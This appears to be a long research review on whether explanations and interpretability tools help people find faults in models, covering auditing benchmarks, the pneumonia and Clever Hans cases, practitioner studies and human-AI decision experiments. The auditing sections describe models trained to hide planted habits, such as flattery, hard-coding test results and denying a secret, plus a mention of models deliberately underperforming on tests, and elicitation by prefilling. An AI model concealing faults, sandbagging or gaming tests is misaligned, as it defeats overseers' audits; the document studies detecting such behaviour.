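1. One copy of Claude receives some activity and writes a description of it.
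2. A second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

A description can contain enough information to reconstruct the activity accurately and still include false statements.

Auditors can also get more information from a model without looking inside it. They can prefill its answer, which means writing the first few words, such as "My secret is:", and letting it continue. They can ask it to write the user's next message instead of its own, or have it continue plain text outside any conversation. In these unusual situations, a model may reveal things it has learned to hide in ordinary chat. Auditors can also ask the model for its reasons.

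### Success with and without each tool

Sheshadri and colleagues compared many of these tools on 56 models. They planted 14 habits in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. The habits included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and hard-coding the expected test results when a programming problem was impossible.

The researchers trained models to have each habit in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the habit, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 made-up documents that described the model as having the habit. Many of the models then revealed the habit when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. Some models only learned to imitate answers that did not reveal the habit. For others, training also penalised answers that did, using a method called KTO.

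The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted habit. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, so each single-tool percentage in the table comes from 896 audits.

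| Extra tool | Audits that found the habit |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts written automatically | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with many prompts written automatically | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts written automatically | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with prompts written by the auditor | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
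| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering adds a pattern to the model's internal activity. In this case, the researchers derived the pattern from honest and dishonest answers. Steering made the auditor perform considerably worse, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads.

Tools that read or changed internal activity helped only with some models. When the models had learned their habit from documents and had only imitated unrevealing answers, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When training had also penalised confessions, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Activation oracles were among the more useful tools. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any type of model.

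How well the best chat-based tools worked also depended on how the models were trained. Having the model continue plain text revealed 86.6% of the habits in one group of document-trained models and 82.6% in the other. But with models trained with demonstrations and KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 lowered it. Nobody knows which of these groups a model with a naturally acquired fault would most resemble.

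Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user discussed specific legislation, and a sparse autoencoder helped an auditor find this habit. In one of these models, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the auditor asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the auditor did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 audits with activation oracles and 15 of 16 with automatic prefilling.

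Other audits failed even though the tool had produced the right clue. In the model that hard-coded test results, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hard-coding. Summaries from Petri helped the auditor find a habit of deferring to mistaken users, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 audits. But they lowered its successes at finding a habit of withholding information to protect animals from 60 to 37 of 64, because the auditor relied on the summaries and explored less for itself. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools.

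The success rates also reflect lenient scoring, since the auditor could make nine wrong guesses in each audit without penalty. In practice, a developer would have to investigate those guesses. The benchmark includes no models without faults, so it doesn't measure how many false leads each tool would produce on a sound model. Some guesses counted as wrong may also describe real faults that the original Llama model already had.

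### Looking inside or asking more questions

Cywiński and colleagues found a similar advantage for chat-based techniques. They trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gave advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, while claiming not to know the user's gender. Another followed a coded instruction, and a third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller language model tried to guess each secret from a single exchange, with or without extra information.

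When the exchange contained a direct question about the secret, prefilling and writing the user's message led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Guessing would get the gender right half the time. Autoencoders and the logit lens also helped in these two cases, but less. No method worked well for the secret word, partly because training had strongly suppressed that exact word.

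With ordinary questions, information from inside the models clearly helped in most cases. As a check, the researchers took the same kind of information from the models before they had learned any secret. That information gave almost no benefit and sometimes misled the guesser, so the useful information must have come from the secret.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled how much an auditor could learn by asking. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, each input listed ten properties of a car, and the model answered whether to buy it. The rule used one to four of these properties. The auditor saw ten inputs with the model's answers, inferred a rule, and used it to predict the model's answers to 90 more inputs.

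Some models had also learned to give their real rule as the reason for an answer. Others had learned to give a false rule based on different properties, and the rest had learned to answer without reasons. The table shows how many answers the auditor predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten answers | Models with no reasons | Models with true reasons | Models with false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
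| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| None, but a program searched for rules that fit | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Gradients and RelP raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points, while the autoencoder did not help. An analysis of the tools' outputs suggests that the autoencoder failed because scores from its features were no better than chance at separating the properties in the rule from the rest, so even a more capable auditor couldn't have used them well. Scores from the gradient methods separated these properties fairly well (an AUC of more than 0.79).

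The program in the last row did about as well as the auditor with gradients, without access to the model's internals. It searched for rules that matched the ten answers and took a vote among them. It was given the kind of rule to look for, an advantage real auditors usually don't have. Even so, its result weakens the case for using internals, because part of what the gradients added could apparently also come from analysing the same answers better.

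Asking more questions also helped. With three answers from each model, RelP improved accuracy by about 10 points for the models with no reasons or false ones. With ten answers, the improvement was 4 to 5 points, and it kept shrinking as the number of answers grew. Access to the internals therefore seems most useful when the auditor can ask only a few questions or doesn't know what to ask. The second case matters because Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in another exercise, auditors without access to the internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

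None of these three benchmarks lets the auditor search the training data, so they can't show whether searching it works better. But some of the chat-based tools recover part of the data indirectly. When asked to continue plain text, a model trained on documents writes in the format of those documents, which probably explains much of that technique's success. Models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers wrote user messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, as users did in the training conversations. A developer who has the data could look for such patterns directly.

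### The model's own reasons

In *Pando*, true reasons raised the auditor's accuracy by 8.8 points and false ones lowered it by 1.9. If these figures held generally, asking for reasons would raise accuracy on average as long as at least 18% of models gave true ones. The loss was probably small because the auditor could compare each stated rule with ten real answers, and it would be larger for someone who saw only the reasons. The 18% threshold is also uncertain because the 1.9-point drop is within the margin of error.

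Researchers had trained those models to give true or false reasons. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) instead rewarded models only for their choice of answer to medical questions, not for their reasoning. The models learned to favour certain answers for some patients, such as rheumatoid arthritis for women or a low dose for Asian patients. The researchers then asked the models to reason step by step and checked whether the reasoning explicitly used the bias.

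An automated auditor examined 163 of these models. The more often a model's reasoning used the bias, the better the auditor described it from conversation alone (a correlation of 0.79). So untrained reasoning can reveal a fault, but not in every model. Some of the correlation may reflect differences between the three kinds of bias, since the auditor did best on race and worst on age. The auditor also started with ten answers in which the bias was present, which made its task considerably easier.

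A model may have no advantage over a trained outsider in predicting its own behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. They also trained each model on the same data about the other. For each model, the other model's predictions were as accurate as its own. Self-explanations may still be useful, since training improved the predictions, but the result gives no sign that they draw on special access to the model's internals.

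OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* (September 2026) also acknowledges that written reasoning may not always reliably show what a model is doing, although the evidence comes mostly from adversarial tests.

### Negative results for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have also done badly on practical tasks outside audits. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. This task resembles the problem of shortcuts, because a good detector has to keep working when the data changes. Linear probes did better and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

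*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on tasks that included finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which apparent improvements disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. Showing that an autoencoder can find a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder is needed to find it.

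Supporters of autoencoders can reply that probes do a different job. A probe needs labelled examples of the property it detects, but an auditor often doesn't know which property matters. Kantamneni and colleagues leave open whether autoencoders are useful for other tasks. Blind audits are a fairer test because the auditors aren't told what to look for, but their results were also mostly disappointing. Those audits used ready-made autoencoders, which may have lacked features for the habits that researchers planted later. Autoencoders trained on the faulty model itself might do better.

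Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only goal. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) compares probes for monitoring how AI systems decide to use tools, some using raw activity and others using autoencoder features. The raw probes did better on every measure reported for new data. The paper still argues for the features because people can inspect them, which matters when tracing the cause of a failure.

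This only helps if the features correspond to something real in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real models, but the result shows that a tidy list can leave most of them out. An incomplete list can still be enough for some tasks, since people repaired the biography classifier well by removing features by hand.

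### Planted habits and natural ones

The way researchers plant a habit in a model affects which tools can find it. Cywiński and colleagues trained an early version of their secret-word models almost entirely on the secret, which made tools that read internal activity look unrealistically effective. After they mixed in a large amount of unrelated conversation, those tools' advantage shrank.

Crude training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a method that compares preferred and rejected answers. This kept the hidden rules but did less damage to the models' general abilities. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most. Among the medical models, those with a race bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but those with a gender bias revealed less if they had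 kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they make it risky to rank tools using only models trained in one way.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by studying behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an automated investigator look for unexpected answers. The investigator then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

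In one case, a model had to explain a short program that included a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrongly described the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. Activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve the predictions. The result was the same when models from two other companies made the predictions, and after an automated search for better ways to use the tools.

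The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. This may explain why the same tools can find planted habits. A secret word stands out when it appears in the activity but nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural fault is often an ordinary part of the prompt and so is harder to notice.

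These results cover only faults that an auditor can expose by editing the prompt. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2. Tools that read the model's internals would be more valuable for faults that prompt edits can't expose, but their findings about those faults are also harder to check.

Explanations might still suggest ideas that an auditor can test in other ways. But Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of odd behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data into English but left the answers in the original language. A developer who suspected this could search the data for mismatched pairs.

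## Case reports and studies of practitioners

In most of the experiments and audits described so far, researchers had planted the fault and knew what people should find. People have also used explanations to find faults that nobody planted, in models trained on real medical records and photographs. Interviews with data scientists and observations of their work show how they usually use explanations.

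### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a formula with one weight for each feature.

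Another model was a list of readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, so a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent home people who badly needed that care. Ross and colleagues cite the same pattern, although they describe the model as predicting a return to hospital.

The project dropped the neural networks in favor of logistic regression, which scored lower but which people could understand. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but its developers could correct this by changing one weight. They could have corrected the neural networks too, such as by removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they worried that they couldn't tell which other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might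 also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk.

We don't know whether this was the right choice, because the project never tried the neural networks on patients. The asthma rule also didn't prove that the networks had the same fault. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned it, while Caruana (2017), in slides for a talk, says "probably". Both claims are inferences from the rules. A more direct test would have been to change the asthma entry in some patients' records and see whether a network's predictions changed.

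Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log odds, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The model has 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs, so a doctor can inspect all of it in 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so being readable did not make it less accurate on this test.

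The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but say that this needs further investigation. The earlier project missed the chest-pain pattern because its rule-based model had not learned a rule about it, according to a summary of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. People who read one model can therefore find a fault in the data but miss others that a different model has picked up.

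The graphs also exposed a problem with how hospitals had recorded the data. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, and when the researchers checked, they found no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently, someone had entered every rate in that range as zero, meaning "normal".

To repair the model, an expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The test set can't show whether this is an improvement. Asthma patients in the test data did survive more often, so the repaired model would probably score slightly worse. The argument for the repair comes from medical knowledge about what would happen to these patients without intensive care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the original model is the correct one for a health insurer, which only needs to forecast how patients will do under the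 usual care. The graph alone therefore doesn't show whether the pattern is a fault, because that depends on how the model will be used.

### Horses with tags and aeroplanes with blue borders

Researchers often call a model's reliance on a shortcut "Clever Hans" behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' faces.

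*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image and feeds the summary into a linear formula. Their average precision on horses, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with horses above the others, was almost equal, at 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

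The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a model's output to give each pixel a score, so that the scores add up to the output. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

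Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The older classifier no longer detected a horse, while the neural network's answer barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled it a horse. These results are good evidence of the shortcut because they don't depend on the heat maps being faithful, although the heat maps showed the researchers what to edit. Someone who needed to detect horses in other photographs could have used this finding to choose between two models with nearly equal scores.

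But the neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so its developers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. The edges of aeroplane photographs are mostly sky, and the network had learned to treat plain blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

People had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes of object without noticing this. The researchers found it only with spectral relevance analysis, a partly automatic method.

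1. The program makes a heat map for every picture in a class and shrinks each map to a coarse grid, such as 20 by 20.
2. It links each map to the few that resemble it most.
3. It looks for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to other maps.
4. A person looks at each group and decides whether the model's strategy makes sense.

The third step uses a matrix W, in which Wᵢⱼ is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, the method computes L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the researchers count the eigenvalues close to zero that come before a sudden jump.

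The method found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. The heat maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. Grouping makes it easier to find a shortcut that affects only some of the pictures, because a person no longer has to come across it by chance. The person still has to decide what counts as a fault. Hurdles, like the tag, aren't horses, but they may be a useful clue in pictures from other horse shows.

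### Searches that find nothing

The blue padding case is unusual because the paper also reports a failed search. People missed the fault, and we know this only because another method found it later. A team that looks through heat maps and sees nothing strange normally has little to publish, and it can't tell whether the model is sound or the search failed.

We can't tell from published cases how often explanations reveal real faults, because ten published discoveries could come from twelve searches or from a thousand. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the well-known demonstrations conflict with studies in which practitioners struggle to find shortcuts using explanations. Selective publication may partly explain this conflict. The published faults may also be unusually easy to recognise. For example, most people can see that a tag in a photo is not part of the horse.

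Case reports are no better at measuring false alarms, because researchers usually don't publish a paper when a strange heat map makes them suspect a model that turns out to be sound. The chest-pain pattern could itself be a false alarm, since Caruana and colleagues had only a plausible reason to distrust it.

A few well-chosen examples can also mislead people about a model, as happened with the word "memorable" in the film-review model that Zhou and colleagues studied. Lapuschkin and colleagues partly guarded against this by averaging the heat maps for each class, which showed that, across the horse pictures, the older classifier relied on the corner with the tag.

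### Who used explanations inside organisations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanations. Most of these struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and some hoped explanations would help narrow down the cause.

In the organisations that used explanations, the main users were the engineers who built the models. They used explanations to check a model before deploying it, and rarely showed them to the people affected by its decisions. Feature attribution was by far the most common kind. None of the interviewees had deployed an explanation of a model as a whole. One researcher thought that senior managers had strongly promoted explanations, which had become a formality in some organisations.

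One company detected drivers' facial expressions from video. Heat maps suggested that its detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, probably because people raise their cheeks when they smile. A smile detector trained on the same data also relied on the mouth, but the engineers didn't mind that. The company seems to have had only the heat maps as evidence, and they are weaker evidence than the edited horse pictures. One of its remedies was to build separate detectors for clues such as yawns and closed eyes, and to combine their outputs using a simple model whose decisions were easier to understand.

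The engineers found heat maps useful for small sets of videos, but could not make sense of them across 100 million frames. Averaging the maps was meaningless because the same pixel shows different things in different frames. They considered grouping similar maps, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, but people would still have had to label the groups.

Another organisation helped banks check models of credit risk. Data scientists first trained a model to the accuracy they wanted. Risk analysts then looked at its feature attributions to see whether it used the features a person would use. This check would catch the horse tag, but because it tests whether the explanation is plausible, it could miss a shortcut that looks sensible. It could also lead analysts to reject a model that uses a reliable feature no person would have thought of.

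The same organisation found that LIME's explanations often went against people's intuition. The cause may have been a flaw in LIME, since other researchers had found that its explanations vary with the randomly altered copies of the input it makes. But a team that picks an explanation method because the results look right may miss surprising results that would have revealed a fault in the model.

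The interviews contain little about people choosing between models by reading explanations. Two organisations had a score for comparing candidate models, based on how much an input has to change before the model's answer changes. The score measures how stable the answers are, not whether the reasons behind them are sound.

These interviews offer little guidance on how teams choose or debug large language models today. The interviews took place before most companies were building products on such models, and the cases involve models that assess loans, classify images or flag posts.

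### Watching data scientists at work

What people say in an interview may differ from what they do, so in *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched data scientists use explanations. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they often faced. They then built six of these problems into a task based on US census data from 1994, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

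Eleven data scientists from the company explored the data and the model in the kind of programming environment they usually used. Six had a readable model of the same family as the pneumonia model, displayed with InterpretML. The other five had a more complex model with SHAP explanations. The researchers asked about each problem area and counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion, or asked for more testing.

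| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages of some high earners filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under several names | 1 of 11 |
| Level of education recorded in two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may not fit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty mistakes are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

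The last two problems depend more on general experience than on careful reading of the charts. For the other four, participants noticed the problem in 11 of 44 chances (25%), and even that rate is probably inflated because the questions directed them to the affected features. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the spike in predicted income at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

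The study shows that professionals can look directly at a chart of a fault and find reasons to dismiss it. All the participants worked with a tool, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped or made people less careful.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real explanations, and the rest saw explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. Few respondents could accurately describe what the charts showed. Those with the readable model answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than those with SHAP, and found the task less demanding. Caruana, one of the paper's authors, helped develop the readable type of model, but the researchers registered the comparison in advance, which makes a biased analysis less likely.

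People who saw the rearranged explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they rated it about as ready to deploy as the others did, and were no more likely to voice suspicions about the model or the tool. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model closer to ready than not. Many based this rating on the model's performance figures and their own past experience. Others used the charts to invent reasons why the model was sensible, even when the charts were nonsense. More experienced data scientists were less likely to approve the model after seeing nonsensical explanations.

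The survey used old census data and had no consequences, so people may take more care with a model they will have to answer for. Making up a story to explain a model's pattern is also not a mistake in itself. Caruana and colleagues did it when their pneumonia model showed a small jump in risk at age 67, which they thought might reflect retirement. For a second jump, at 86, they suggested training the model on another sample of patients to see whether the jump persisted. Many survey respondents gave a story without suggesting a way to check it. One approved of the model's higher income predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to have inherited assets.

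## Experiments in which people decide with a model's advice

The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had to judge a whole model. Once a model is in use, someone usually has to decide what to do with each of its answers. For example, a doctor can accept or overrule a suggested diagnosis. Explanations are supposed to help by showing which suggestions are wrong.

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that a person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Overreliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong.

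### How persuasion can raise accuracy

Consider a decision with two options, such as whether a review is positive or negative. Let p be the chance that the model is right. Let a be how often people accept its advice when it is right, and w how often they accept it when it is wrong. People end up with the right answer if they accept right advice or reject wrong advice, so

joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − w)

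The table uses a model that is right 80% of the time.

| How people respond | a | w | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| See advice without an explanation | 0.80 | 0.60 | 72% |
| See an explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 0.90 | 0.70 | 78% |
| See an explanation that helps them tell right advice from wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 | 86% |
| Accept everything | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The convincing explanation raises joint accuracy by six points even though people now accept more wrong advice. If an explanation raises the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice by the same amount d, joint accuracy changes by (2p − 1)·d, which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. So people who decide better with explanations than they would alone may only have become more compliant, without being better informed.

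Synergy is stronger evidence, because someone who accepts everything can only match the model. To beat the model, people need

(1 − p)·(1 − w) > p·(1 − a)

which means that they must reject wrong advice more often than they reject right advice, counting all the cases. A model that is right 80% of the time gives four pieces of right advice for each wrong one, so people must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong piece as a right one. In the third row they are ten times as likely.

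Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions for synergy that depend on how well people and AI correct each other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they found a "dominance trap", in which a model's large lead in accuracy can make people less likely to correct it.

Many early studies measured how much AI advice improved people's decisions in settings where persuading people to follow the advice could be enough to improve them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which people did better with explained advice, but the AI alone did better still. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Someone who accepted 83% of the AI's advice at random, without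 reading the reviews or the explanations, would also have scored about 74.6%.

### A model about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which blindly accepting the AI's answers would not help people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks and chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with beer reviews in one and book reviews in the other. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set. In the third task, participants answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI got 65% of these right.

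Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, meaning its estimated chance of being right. The rest saw both of these and one of three kinds of explanation.

- Some explanations supported only the recommended answer, by highlighting the words in the review that most favoured it.
- Some supported the two most likely answers, so that people also saw the case against the recommendation.
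- Adaptive explanations supported only the recommended answer when the AI was confident, and the top two answers when it was not.

LIME produced the highlights for the reviews, except in one condition, where a researcher chose them by hand. For the LSAT, which requires logical reasoning, the explanations were short written arguments based on those in a test preparation book. Each condition had about 100 participants. After every example, participants learned whether they were right. Those judging reviews earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach just by following the AI.

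People and the AI together did better than either alone in every condition with AI advice, but explanations did not add to this gain. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the recommended answer. The margin of error on the difference between the last two figures is about 1.5 points, so the highlights cannot have helped much on these reviews. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy on the books or the LSAT either. Explanations chosen by hand did no better, so poor highlighting by LIME was probably not the only cause.

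The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an argument only for the recommended answer did better when that answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Because the review tasks had only two possible answers, this means they accepted both right and wrong advice more often. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews, so a two-point rise in accuracy on the other 42 would cancel out a ten-point fall on those 8.

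The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the recommended answer improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

Adaptive explanations made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy. How helpful people find an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-chosen version said that the AI's assistance helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

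The explanations may have added so little partly because the AI's confidence figure already gave people a rough way to tell good advice from bad. Some reported accepting any advice with confidence above a threshold such as 85%. Explanations might add more where an AI has no reliable confidence figure. The participants were crowd workers doing short tasks, so the results may not apply to doctors or other experts.

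### Making people decide first

People in these experiments usually saw the AI's recommendation before they had thought about the answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", meaning ways to make people think first. Their 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and replace it with one that had fewer but tasted similar.

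The AI was a simulation that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour for each. Some participants saw all this immediately, with or without a note about the AI's confidence. In the forcing designs, participants saw it only after they had made their own choice, waited 30 seconds, or clicked a button to ask for it.

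| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Without AI, people found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong. When the AI's advice and explanation appeared immediately, they found it in fewer than one in ten. Forcing reduced this loss, but people still did much worse on these meals than without AI.

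Forcing did not improve accuracy overall, because it also made people reject more good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals that counted, so the figures in the table imply that accuracy on the meals where it was right fell from about 72% to about 67%. Both groups with AI did better than people alone, which is augmentation, but worse than the AI alone, so there was no synergy.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay or a button. It can show that the timing of explained advice matters, but because no group saw the AI's advice without an explanation, it can't show whether the explanations caused the overreliance.

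People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy mental effort, though this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, these people improved from 8% to 29% at finding the right ingredient, but the others improved almost as much, from 9% to 26%. The gap was clearer for the full task, which also required the best replacement.

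### Explanations that make checking cheap

A person may also accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and checking always reveals the right answer. Checking then changes the result in only one case in five, so it is worthwhile only if the effort is less than a fifth of the value of a right answer. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by letting the person check with less effort.

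*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

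The first experiment, which had 340 participants, used small, medium and large mazes, with the largest a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Without highlighted paths, people accepted more wrong advice on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighting paths made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on large ones. In an exploratory analysis, it also improved accuracy on large mazes. Tracing a path through a large maze is much quicker than solving it, while a small maze is easy to solve without help.

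In the later experiments, people accepted wrong advice less often when the explanation was easier to check. For example, a highlighted path is easier to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted wrong advice less often when a right answer earned them more money. This suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about where to spend effort, rather than an unavoidable bias.

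The experiments show that people can use a good explanation, but not that real explanation methods produce such explanations. The researchers wrote the paths themselves and made sure every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A heat map or a list of influential words rarely contains anything as obvious as a path through a wall.

### Can people verify the answer?

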